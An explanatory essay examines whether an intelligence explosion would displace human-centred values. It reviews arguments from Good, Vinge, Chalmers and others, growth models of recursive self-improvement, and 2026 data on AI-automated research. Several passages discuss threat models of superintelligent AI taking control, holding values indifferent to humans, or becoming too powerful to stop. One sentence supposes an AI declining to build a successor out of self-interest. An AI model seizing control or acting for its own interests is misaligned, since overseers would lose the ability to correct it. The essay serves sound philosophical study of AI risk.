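# Whether a technological singularity would undermine human-centred values, and what such claims assume

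## What the claim says and the premises it rests on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then design still more intelligent machines, setting human history on a very different course. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this would undermine human-centred values. Roughly, they expect the most capable machines to determine what happens in the world, and human concerns to stop shaping it unless the machines pursue the same ends.

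The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines such a machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Several later authors leave out this condition when they quote him. Good was not an alarmist, and the paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

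Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name and took a darker view than Good. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, but also that large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humanity than people are tools of rabbits.

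### Three senses of "singularity"

The word soon came to cover several different claims. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and set out a modest core claim and a strong one for each.

Advocates of accelerating change, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hold that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon is the idea that once there are minds smarter than human ones, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being equally smart. Someone who could always predict the chess computer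 Deep Blue's moves, for example, would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Good's intelligence explosion, which is also Yudkowsky's view, is the idea that greater intelligence makes it easier to increase intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

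In Yudkowsky's view, the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim by making a prediction and the intelligence explosion claim by assuming that progress keeps its old pace.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes looser and stricter senses of the word. Loosely, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The arithmetic for speed comes from an early article by Yudkowsky. Suppose that AI systems working as engineers need two years of work, as they experience it, to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers now run twice as fast, so the next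 doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit within that time. Chalmers grants that physics as currently understood does not allow this, and he settles on a moderate sense, in which the word means the intelligence explosion that Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

All these usages are still current. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His usage is much closer to accelerating change than to Good's.

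An argument about values depends heavily on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Human values can lose their influence on the world only if something else takes over that influence, and accelerating change alone provides nothing that could. People who receive new technology faster and faster may feel rushed and handle it badly, but they and their institutions still choose what to do with it. The event horizon sense has a different problem. Anyone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable cannot also predict that it will contain little of what humans value. The weaker claim that the future will be very strange is easier to defend, but human values might do well in a strange future.

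Only the intelligence explosion introduces systems far more capable than people, whose goals people may or may not have chosen. Vinge seems to have recognised this. He writes of a point where "our models must be discarded", but he also calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity and describes the minds of the later era in some detail, which he could hardly do if nothing past that point could be predicted.

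Here, "the singularity" means an intelligence explosion together with the break in human history it would bring. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above human level, as each generation of systems designs a more capable one. It is a special case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same. Recursive self-improvement in general need not accelerate, and people may take part in it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology, and one that needs AI-driven chip production as well.

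Chalmers also defined the levels of machine intelligence that most philosophers now use to describe the process. By AI he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which is far more demanding than the everyday sense that covers chess programs and spam filters. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies all three predictions with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

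Chalmers does not count higher speed alone as higher intelligence. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a system could reach AI++ without being conscious. He also assumes that one measure of intelligence applies to every system, a simplification he later relaxes.

### Which values, and what would undermine them

"Human-centred values" is about as ambiguous as "singularity". The phrase may mean any values that humans hold. One of these is the relief of suffering, which is not specifically about people and which a machine could in principle pursue as well as they do, or better. On a narrower reading, the phrase means values that give humans special standing, such as the priority many people give to human interests over those of animals or machines. It can also mean values that only human activity can realise. Self-government is the clearest example, because a community governs itself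 only when its own members make the decisions, however kind or competent an outsider might be.

A machine could satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Chalmers considers a system that values human existence only insofar as it values all conscious or intelligent life, and he thinks the chances of human survival under it are unclear at best. Such a system would share a value that many humans hold but give humans no special standing. A system devoted to human happiness would give them that standing but perhaps leave them nothing to decide. Chalmers also mentions AI systems whose greatest value is human happiness, but he would still much prefer humans to be the machines' peers, because living as their inferiors threatens to make human lives much less significant.

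It is also unclear whose values are at stake, a problem the legal philosopher John Danaher raised in *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. People worry that advanced AI will be unfriendly to "us", which might mean human beings as they now are. But people might enhance their own minds along the way and end up with different values. They may not regret the change, any more than adults regret having outgrown the values of childhood. Whether anything has gone wrong then depends on whether "us" means present-day humans or the enhanced people who come later.

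Values of any of these kinds could be undermined in at least five ways. Most obviously, the people who hold them may die. They may also survive and keep wanting the same things but lose their influence over what happens, which is roughly the position rabbits are in with respect to humans.

Or people may come to value other things. Chalmers warns of an AI++ that might fulfil human values by changing them. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, then writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Suppose somebody programs a very powerful machine to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. Human desires are incoherent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so the machine might well satisfy desires more fully by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for the desires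 people have now.

Values may also lose their justification when a belief that supported them turns out to be false. Somebody who puts human interests first because humans are the most intelligent beings around would lose that reason once a machine surpassed them, even if the machine never disobeyed an order. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a related remark from 1951 by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, that even if people could keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". Vinge suspects that the damage would go deeper. He argues that the ordinary frame of good and evil rests on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds that exchange little information, and that it would not fit minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves.

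Finally, acting on a value may lose its point. Chalmers touches on this when he lists, among the possible drawbacks of an intelligence explosion, that some intellectual pursuits might come to seem pointless.

This last kind of loss can occur on its own. A city might have a machine that can prove or refute any mathematical conjecture within minutes. Its mathematicians would still be alive, and they would have as much influence as before because they vote for a council that can switch the machine off. They would value discovering proofs as highly as ever, and nothing would have shown that they were wrong to. But a mathematician who was about to spend ten years on a conjecture would lose much of her reason to start, because the machine could give her the answer that day. If the machine instead ran the council and did not release its proofs, she would have that reason again but no say in how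 the city is run.

The argument about the singularity is mainly about displacement, where human-centred values no longer have much influence on what happens, whether or not humans survive. When people lose their influence, their values normally lose it too. Death would usually have the same effect, though if machines outlived humanity and went on relieving suffering, at least one human value would still have influence. If people come to value other things, their earlier values lose influence, and whether that is a misfortune is an open question. Whether values lose their justification or their point is a separate matter. In the first version of the city, the inhabitants' values still determine what happens, so there is no displacement, and anyone who thinks the inhabitants' situation is the real threat needs a different argument from the one below.

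### The danger as Chalmers states it, and five premises behind it

Chalmers assumes that AI systems will have goals, desires or preferences of some sort, all of which he calls "values" in a very broad sense. He admits that this assumption may be anthropomorphic. Given it, he thinks that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values exists at any point, "we can expect disaster (relative to our values) to ensue". In his view, it is enough for the system to be "merely neutral with respect to some of our values". He gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is indifferent to whether humans exist, and he thinks humans could not expect to survive it in the long run.

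Chalmers does not explain in that passage why indifference should be so dangerous, but he notes elsewhere in the paper that humans and AI systems may compete for space, energy and other physical resources. Presumably, research on a vast scale would use up these resources, and a system indifferent to humans would have no reason to leave them a share. The bracketed phrase in his sentence makes the disaster relative to human values, and Chalmers leaves room for the view that the replacement of humans could be good from a more neutral standpoint. For him, the danger starts at AI+, well short of superintelligence. Danaher likewise thinks that many of the consequences would follow from AI+ without an intelligence explosion, though perhaps in a milder form.

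Chalmers does not lay the argument out premise by premise. Five assumptions seem to carry it:

1. The growth premise: AI systems that improve AI will reach superintelligence, and soon.
2. The control premise: once there is superintelligence, what it values will largely determine what happens.
3. The independence premise: greater intelligence does not by itself bring human or moral values.
4. The narrow-target premise: AI values that only roughly match human ones would still lead to the loss of most of what humans value.
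5. The persistence premise: wrong values in AI systems will not correct themselves over later generations, and right ones may be lost.

Most of these premises can be traced to Chalmers's paper. The growth premise is his argument for AI++, which relies on a proportionality thesis, roughly that a gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He states the control premise more cautiously than this report does, writing only that an AI++'s values "may" largely determine what happens. On the independence premise, he tentatively sides with David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, against Immanuel Kant, who held that reason itself favours some values over others.

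For persistence, he gives the example of a crisis in which saving the world might require the immediate creation of a powerful successor system (an AI system that an earlier one designs or trains, wholly or partly), with no time to get its values right. The narrow-target premise comes more from writers such as Muehlhauser and Helm, who hold that human values are complex and hard to specify. Nearly all humans value the relief of suffering, but a machine whose only aim was to minimise human suffering would, they point out, seemingly find a painless way to kill everyone.

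If the premises are true, the conclusion follows in a few steps. Superintelligence will exist before people have had long to prepare for it (the growth premise), and what happens afterwards will depend largely on what it values (the control premise). Human-centred values will therefore keep their influence only if the superintelligence shares them, or at least has values that lead it to give human ones their due. The match must be close (the narrow-target premise). Intelligence alone will not produce a close match (the independence premise), and later generations of machines will not correct the values that earlier ones got wrong (the persistence premise). Leaving luck aside, a close match therefore depends on the people who build the systems. They would have to instil the right values to begin with and ensure that those values survive every later redesign. If they fail at either task, human-centred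 values will be displaced.

"Instil" has to be read broadly here. When Chalmers discusses how an AI might get its values, he covers direct programming and also learning, in which the makers influence the result only through the starting state, the learning procedure and the behaviour they reward. The word should also cover cases where engineers build AI+ by copying human brains into computers or enhancing living ones. Chalmers expects such systems to start out with much the same basic values as the people they came from. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly set that route aside, and the argument applies most naturally to systems built from scratch.

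Each premise rules out a way that human-centred values might survive. Without the growth premise, the rest might be true of a being that never arrives, or that arrives so slowly that people can study each generation before they allow the next. Without the control premise, a superintelligence could have very odd values while other parties still made most of the decisions. If the independence premise is false, a sufficiently intelligent system might work out for itself what is worth valuing. If wrong values correct themselves, a bad start matters much less. If the target is wide, the builders need only come somewhere near it.

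Nearly all the premises contain words of degree, such as "soon", "largely", "roughly" and "most", so a critic who weakens one of them will often weaken the conclusion without defeating it. The phrase "what it values" suggests a single superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm openly assume this for simplicity, and remark that several such systems might compete for resources for years or decades, with consequences even harder to predict.

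How much the builders would have to instil depends on which human-centred values are at stake. For the relief of suffering, it might be enough that the superintelligence had a full set of sound moral values, whatever their source. That might not be enough to protect the special standing of humans, because a perfectly impartial system could give human interests no more weight than those of other conscious beings, including machines, and morality might not forbid this. Self-government is the hardest case, because people mostly do not govern themselves if a superintelligence largely determines what happens, even if its goals for them match their own. Self-government would survive only if the machine also valued leaving decisions to people and did so. An argument about values like self-government therefore depends mostly on the control premise, while an argument about suffering depends on it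 much less.

### A conditional conclusion and an unconditional one

The five premises support the conditional conclusion that the singularity will displace human-centred values unless people instil those values in AI systems and the values last. People who make this argument mostly assert only this conditional claim, though readers often draw the stronger conclusion that displacement will happen.

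Good treated the displacement of human values as conditional. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he foresaw an "explosion" that might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and he thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". The condition about docility in his 1965 paper is in the same spirit. Chalmers also makes disaster conditional, and he adds that superintelligent systems that shared human values would presumably be able to make the world accord with those values. Muehlhauser and Helm say the result could be disastrous if a self-improving AI became too powerful for anyone to stop and its goals differed from human goals. Yudkowsky also treats displacement as conditional, at least in the work that Chalmers discusses. He advocates AI whose designers can prove that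 it and all its successors will keep certain benign values, which would make no sense if he thought displacement certain.

Turing comes nearer to the unconditional claim. In another passage from 1951, he thought it probable that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". The passage appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). He attached no condition about the machines' aims, but he mentioned only control. If he was right, humans would lose self-government, but whether suffering was relieved would depend on what the machines did with that control.

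Vinge is harder to place because his claim about the event is unconditional, but he is more hopeful about values. He holds that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it, and he announces the end of the human era. He also writes that people can still set the initial conditions, much as small things set off an avalanche, and he thinks that much of what humans value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost.

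Danaher's blog post shows most clearly what it would take to move from a conditional prediction of catastrophe to an unconditional one. He divides the subject into three theses: there will be an intelligence explosion; AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals antithetical to human ones, or to act against human goals; and the creation of such an unfriendly AI+ is inevitable. In the strong version of the third thesis, the unfriendly system will also have the power to realise its goals. In the weaker version, people might still contain it. Together, the first two theses and the strong version of the third imply unconditional catastrophe. Danaher does not assert this combination. He puts the probability of AI+ at about 0.75, thinks a highly competent AI+ would more likely than not have antithetical goals, and says he is most pessimistic about inevitability.

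The reason he gives for his pessimism is that people will probably build a technology that is feasible, strategically useful and rewarding to its makers. This is a reason to expect AI+, but expecting an unfriendly AI+ requires the further premise that the builders will fail to make it friendly. That premise is the difference between the unconditional conclusion and the conditional one.

One argument for the addition is that there are a vast number of possible minds, most with values opposed to human ones. Danaher objects that this treats every possible mind as equally likely to come into existence, which may well be untrue of minds that people design for their own purposes. Vinge argues instead that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competing builders would favour the more dangerous model. Chalmers agrees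 that financial, intellectual and military rivalry may push builders to ignore constraints on an AI's values, but he still spends much of his paper on what those constraints should be.

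## Whether self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion

The growth premise holds that AI systems that improve AI will soon reach superintelligence. I. J. Good thought this followed almost directly from the ability of an ultraintelligent machine to design better ones. But the improvements might be small and get smaller with each generation. Chalmers tried to close this gap in the argument with a proof by mathematical induction.

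### Chalmers's induction

Suppose people build a system, AI₁, that is more intelligent than any human and 10% more intelligent than its makers. Chalmers argues that AI₁ could build an AI₂ at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that AI₂ could do the same. Unless something prevents this (a "defeater"), the series will pass any given level of intelligence. He suggests a hundred times human intelligence as an example of superintelligence.

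Every step relies on the proportionality thesis, which says that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems rises at least in proportion to its own intelligence. AI₀ designed AI₁, so the best system AI₀ could design was at least as intelligent as AI₁. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀ and therefore 10% better at design, its own best design will be at least 10% more intelligent than AI₁. Without the thesis, there is no guarantee that AI₂ will be a comparable advance.

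If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, superintelligence in the hundredfold sense takes 49 generations, by which point intelligence is about 107 times the starting level. Chalmers also considers gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21), and the first four generations supply nearly all of that increase.

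In an intermediate case, the gains shrink as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n. Intelligence then grows without limit, but takes roughly 60 billion billion generations to grow a hundredfold. An argument that superintelligence will arrive eventually can therefore be sound without supporting the growth premise, which includes the word "soon".

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm, so he insists on a measure that fits people's intuitive comparisons.

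His positive evidence for the thesis is brief. He argues that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs "nothing of importance".

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles to an explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, as in the 21% case. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with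 a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

Correlation obstacles arise because "intelligence" may not be a single capacity. To avoid assuming that it is, Chalmers restates the argument with two capacities. One amplifies itself, as programming ability might. The other is something people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or win a war. The second will explode only if it increases with the first, and it might not. For example, a machine that wrote ever better programs could remain mediocre at diplomacy. Chalmers replies that a machine that excels at design need not have the other abilities itself if it can build systems that do.

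Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be situational, such as a shortage of energy, or motivational. People may not want to create AI+ or may actively prevent it, and an AI+ may decline to build a successor because it sees that doing so is not in its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely of all the obstacles.

### What growth equations imply

The arithmetic of generations leaves out how long each generation takes. Most recent models put time in from the start. Let A be some measure of AI capability. The usual assumption is that its rate of change depends on its present level:

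dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r describes the returns. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate at which A grows, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With r = ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r = 2, it takes half as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic, and the point at which A becomes infinite is a singularity in the strict sense.

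Diminishing returns are weaker in this equation than in Chalmers's example. When r is below 1, A still grows without limit, but more and more slowly, whereas gains that halve in every generation level off at a total of 21%. A critic who appeals to diminishing returns therefore has to say how severe they are.

In the equation, growth is either at most exponential or goes to infinity at a definite date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that these are the only two options because the equation raises A to a power. If the rate of change is A × log(A) instead, A grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. Such cases occupy a very narrow zone within continuous models, and Ord says he would have regarded them as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long the feedback loop takes.

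AI developers improve their systems in discrete steps, because they have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many generations can occur by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite too, however large the improvements are. For example, if a new generation appeared every 12 months and squared the capability of the last, a score of 10 would become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Capability would grow far faster than exponentially, but without a singularity.

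Now suppose the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The times add up to 24 months, by which point infinitely many generations would have passed. Even if each added only one point to the score, the total would exceed every finite number within two years. Ord proves that a singularity requires only that the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and that capability grow without bound over infinitely many generations. If the generation times shrink too slowly, even very large gains per generation won't produce a singularity.

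Chalmers's steady 10% gains can be set against several schedules. The table gives the time needed for 49 generations, which is a hundredfold increase.

| Length of successive generations | Time to a hundredfold increase | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months every time | 49 years | No |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months, then 1 month every time | about 5½ years | No |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by n) | about 4½ years | No |
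| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving for ever | just under 2 years | Yes |

The difference between 49 years and five would matter much more to people preparing for superintelligence than the difference between five and two. Yet the mathematical singularity divides the table between five years and two.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting the software around a fixed model, but these affect only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably soon run out of improvements. Loops that involve new chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would start at its human-driven exponential rate, speed up as machines took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential, and then flatten as capability neared a ceiling. The training data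 or the type of hardware might set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Defenders of the hypothesis usually have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold increase would take twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years, so most defenders assume faster growth.

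Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that the claim that self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often slows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion.

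Another reason to doubt that self-improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, so keeping that pace took far more money and staff. Thorstad insists that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers, so machines that replaced them would also find the easy discoveries already made.

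Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. His fourth reason is physical constraints. Transistors were already about ten atoms across, circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, since the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by that factor.

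This last reason is weaker than it looks. Ord observes that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, the odds that one player will beat another, and that the same progress is exponential on that measure. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance with a consistent exponential trend. Researchers have since found such a trend in the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord warns, however, that such a measure could go to infinity merely because a system had become perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks. The proportionality thesis is about how much better a system becomes at designing its successor, and none of these measures settles that.

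Thorstad's objections to the Turing example are stronger. He objects that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available and nobody had yet met a bottleneck. Hardly anyone denies that returns were high then, but the thesis requires them to stay high through dozens of generations. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that he was only slightly better at design than an average person, given what he designed.

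Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, but they do not show that it is false. To argue that it is false, Thorstad relies on his general reasons for doubt, chiefly diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Recent growth models treat these two quite differently from each other.

### Why diminishing returns might not be enough

In the growth model that economists adopted from Charles Jones, a technology improves at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of the technology. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work. If ideas do get harder to find (β > 0) and the number of researchers is fixed, growth is slower than exponential. Ordinary industries have avoided a slowdown by hiring more and more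 researchers.

When AI systems do the research, additional researchers can come from more efficient software. Ord explains this with a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in which A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, so A enters the equation twice and its total exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β.

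If β were 0.4 and λ were 0.7, to take invented values, a fixed staff would need about a third longer for each doubling of efficiency than for the last. A staff of AI systems that grew with efficiency would need about a fifth less time for each doubling than for the one before, even though ideas were just as hard to find as in the first case. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and later Eth and Davidson, have tried to estimate such returns from the history of software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, read these estimates as showing that past improvements do not sustain acceleration by themselves. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends on the additional feedback from AI labour.

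Declining research productivity alone does not rule out an explosion. To rule one out, Thorstad has to claim that productivity declines faster than the AI workforce can grow to offset it. He acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis already include the decline in their models.

Estimates from such reasoning vary widely. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* gives a range of 2 to 20 times the current pace of progress, drawn from interviews with AI researchers. It also mentions Tom Davidson's suggestion that capabilities might increase a thousandfold in a year. Davidson compares the perhaps few dozen people who now produce the biggest innovations with the millions of AI researchers a company could run.

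The reply has two weaknesses. Ord notes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same quality, and does not model growth in intelligence. He regards the model as a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a million researchers of the same quality may all be stuck on the same problem.

The other weakness is bottlenecks, and here Thorstad's case holds up much better. The model holds computing power fixed and assumes that more AI labour can make good use of it. But AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments cannot replace each other, the additional researchers will have to wait for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider a related case where a system has two necessary components and AI can help to improve only one. As that component improves,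 the other accounts for a growing share of the total cost, until further progress on the first hardly matters. They think AI progress is likely to come in growth spurts like this. A spurt might be dramatic, but it would end unless AI also learned to improve the limiting component.

Companies could use growing revenue to buy more chips, which would loosen the constraint. This feedback loop is slower than one that relies on software alone, because companies must first earn or raise the money, and then someone has to build the factories and power stations.

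### The evidence from 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. The AI company Anthropic reported in its September 2026 R&D Automation Index that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

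The two findings are compatible, because machines can take over a large share of the work without an equally large gain in speed. If machines did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The real figure may be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from October 2026, gives more detailed measurements. The estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the process.

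OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, a gain of about two-thirds. By contrast, Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated their productivity gain at roughly fourfold.

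Such surveys deserve caution. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Outsiders have little other evidence. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of their progress comes from ideas that AI systems generated. They add that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

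All these figures describe how much AI contributes, but an explosion depends on whether that contribution is large enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to find out. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

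The first number is the return to research, which compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. The second is how much AI capability rises as software becomes more efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The third, the increase in research effort that each additional point brings, is almost unknown, but the product can exceed 1 only if this increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

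Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they think is very likely an overestimate, would amount to only about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would require a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

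On these figures, AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, but the margin is not very reassuring. The 9% is an average over a period in which the models became much more useful, so the latest points may be worth considerably more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop will soon become strong enough to sustain acceleration. However, they assume that research effort has only tripled each year, while OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than they assume, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

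The futurist Ramez Naam sees a wider gap in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Two careful estimates from the same month therefore put the loop below the self-sustaining level at present, though they differ severalfold on the size of the shortfall.

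Better measurements would help, but probably less than one might hope. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, whose reproduction number exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1. Ord adds that a singularity depends on how returns behave over the whole course of growth, so measurements over a limited stretch can't show whether one will happen. He still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against it.

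In November 2026, the blogger therandomarchivist wrote in *2027* that OpenAI had rated a later model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in its capacity for AI self-improvement. This is the newest report but one of the weakest, because it is second-hand and such a rating would not show that the self-improvement loop sustains itself.

The 2026 evidence also bears on correlation obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and the self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones. AI is best at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, so acceleration might stay within software, mathematics and similar fields while abilities that are harder to check lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The acceleration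 might not stay confined to those fields, because a narrow system could discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would help in every field.

### Motivation as an obstacle

In 2010, Chalmers expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of will. This was a guess about people who did not yet have the choice, though some of them had it by 2026.

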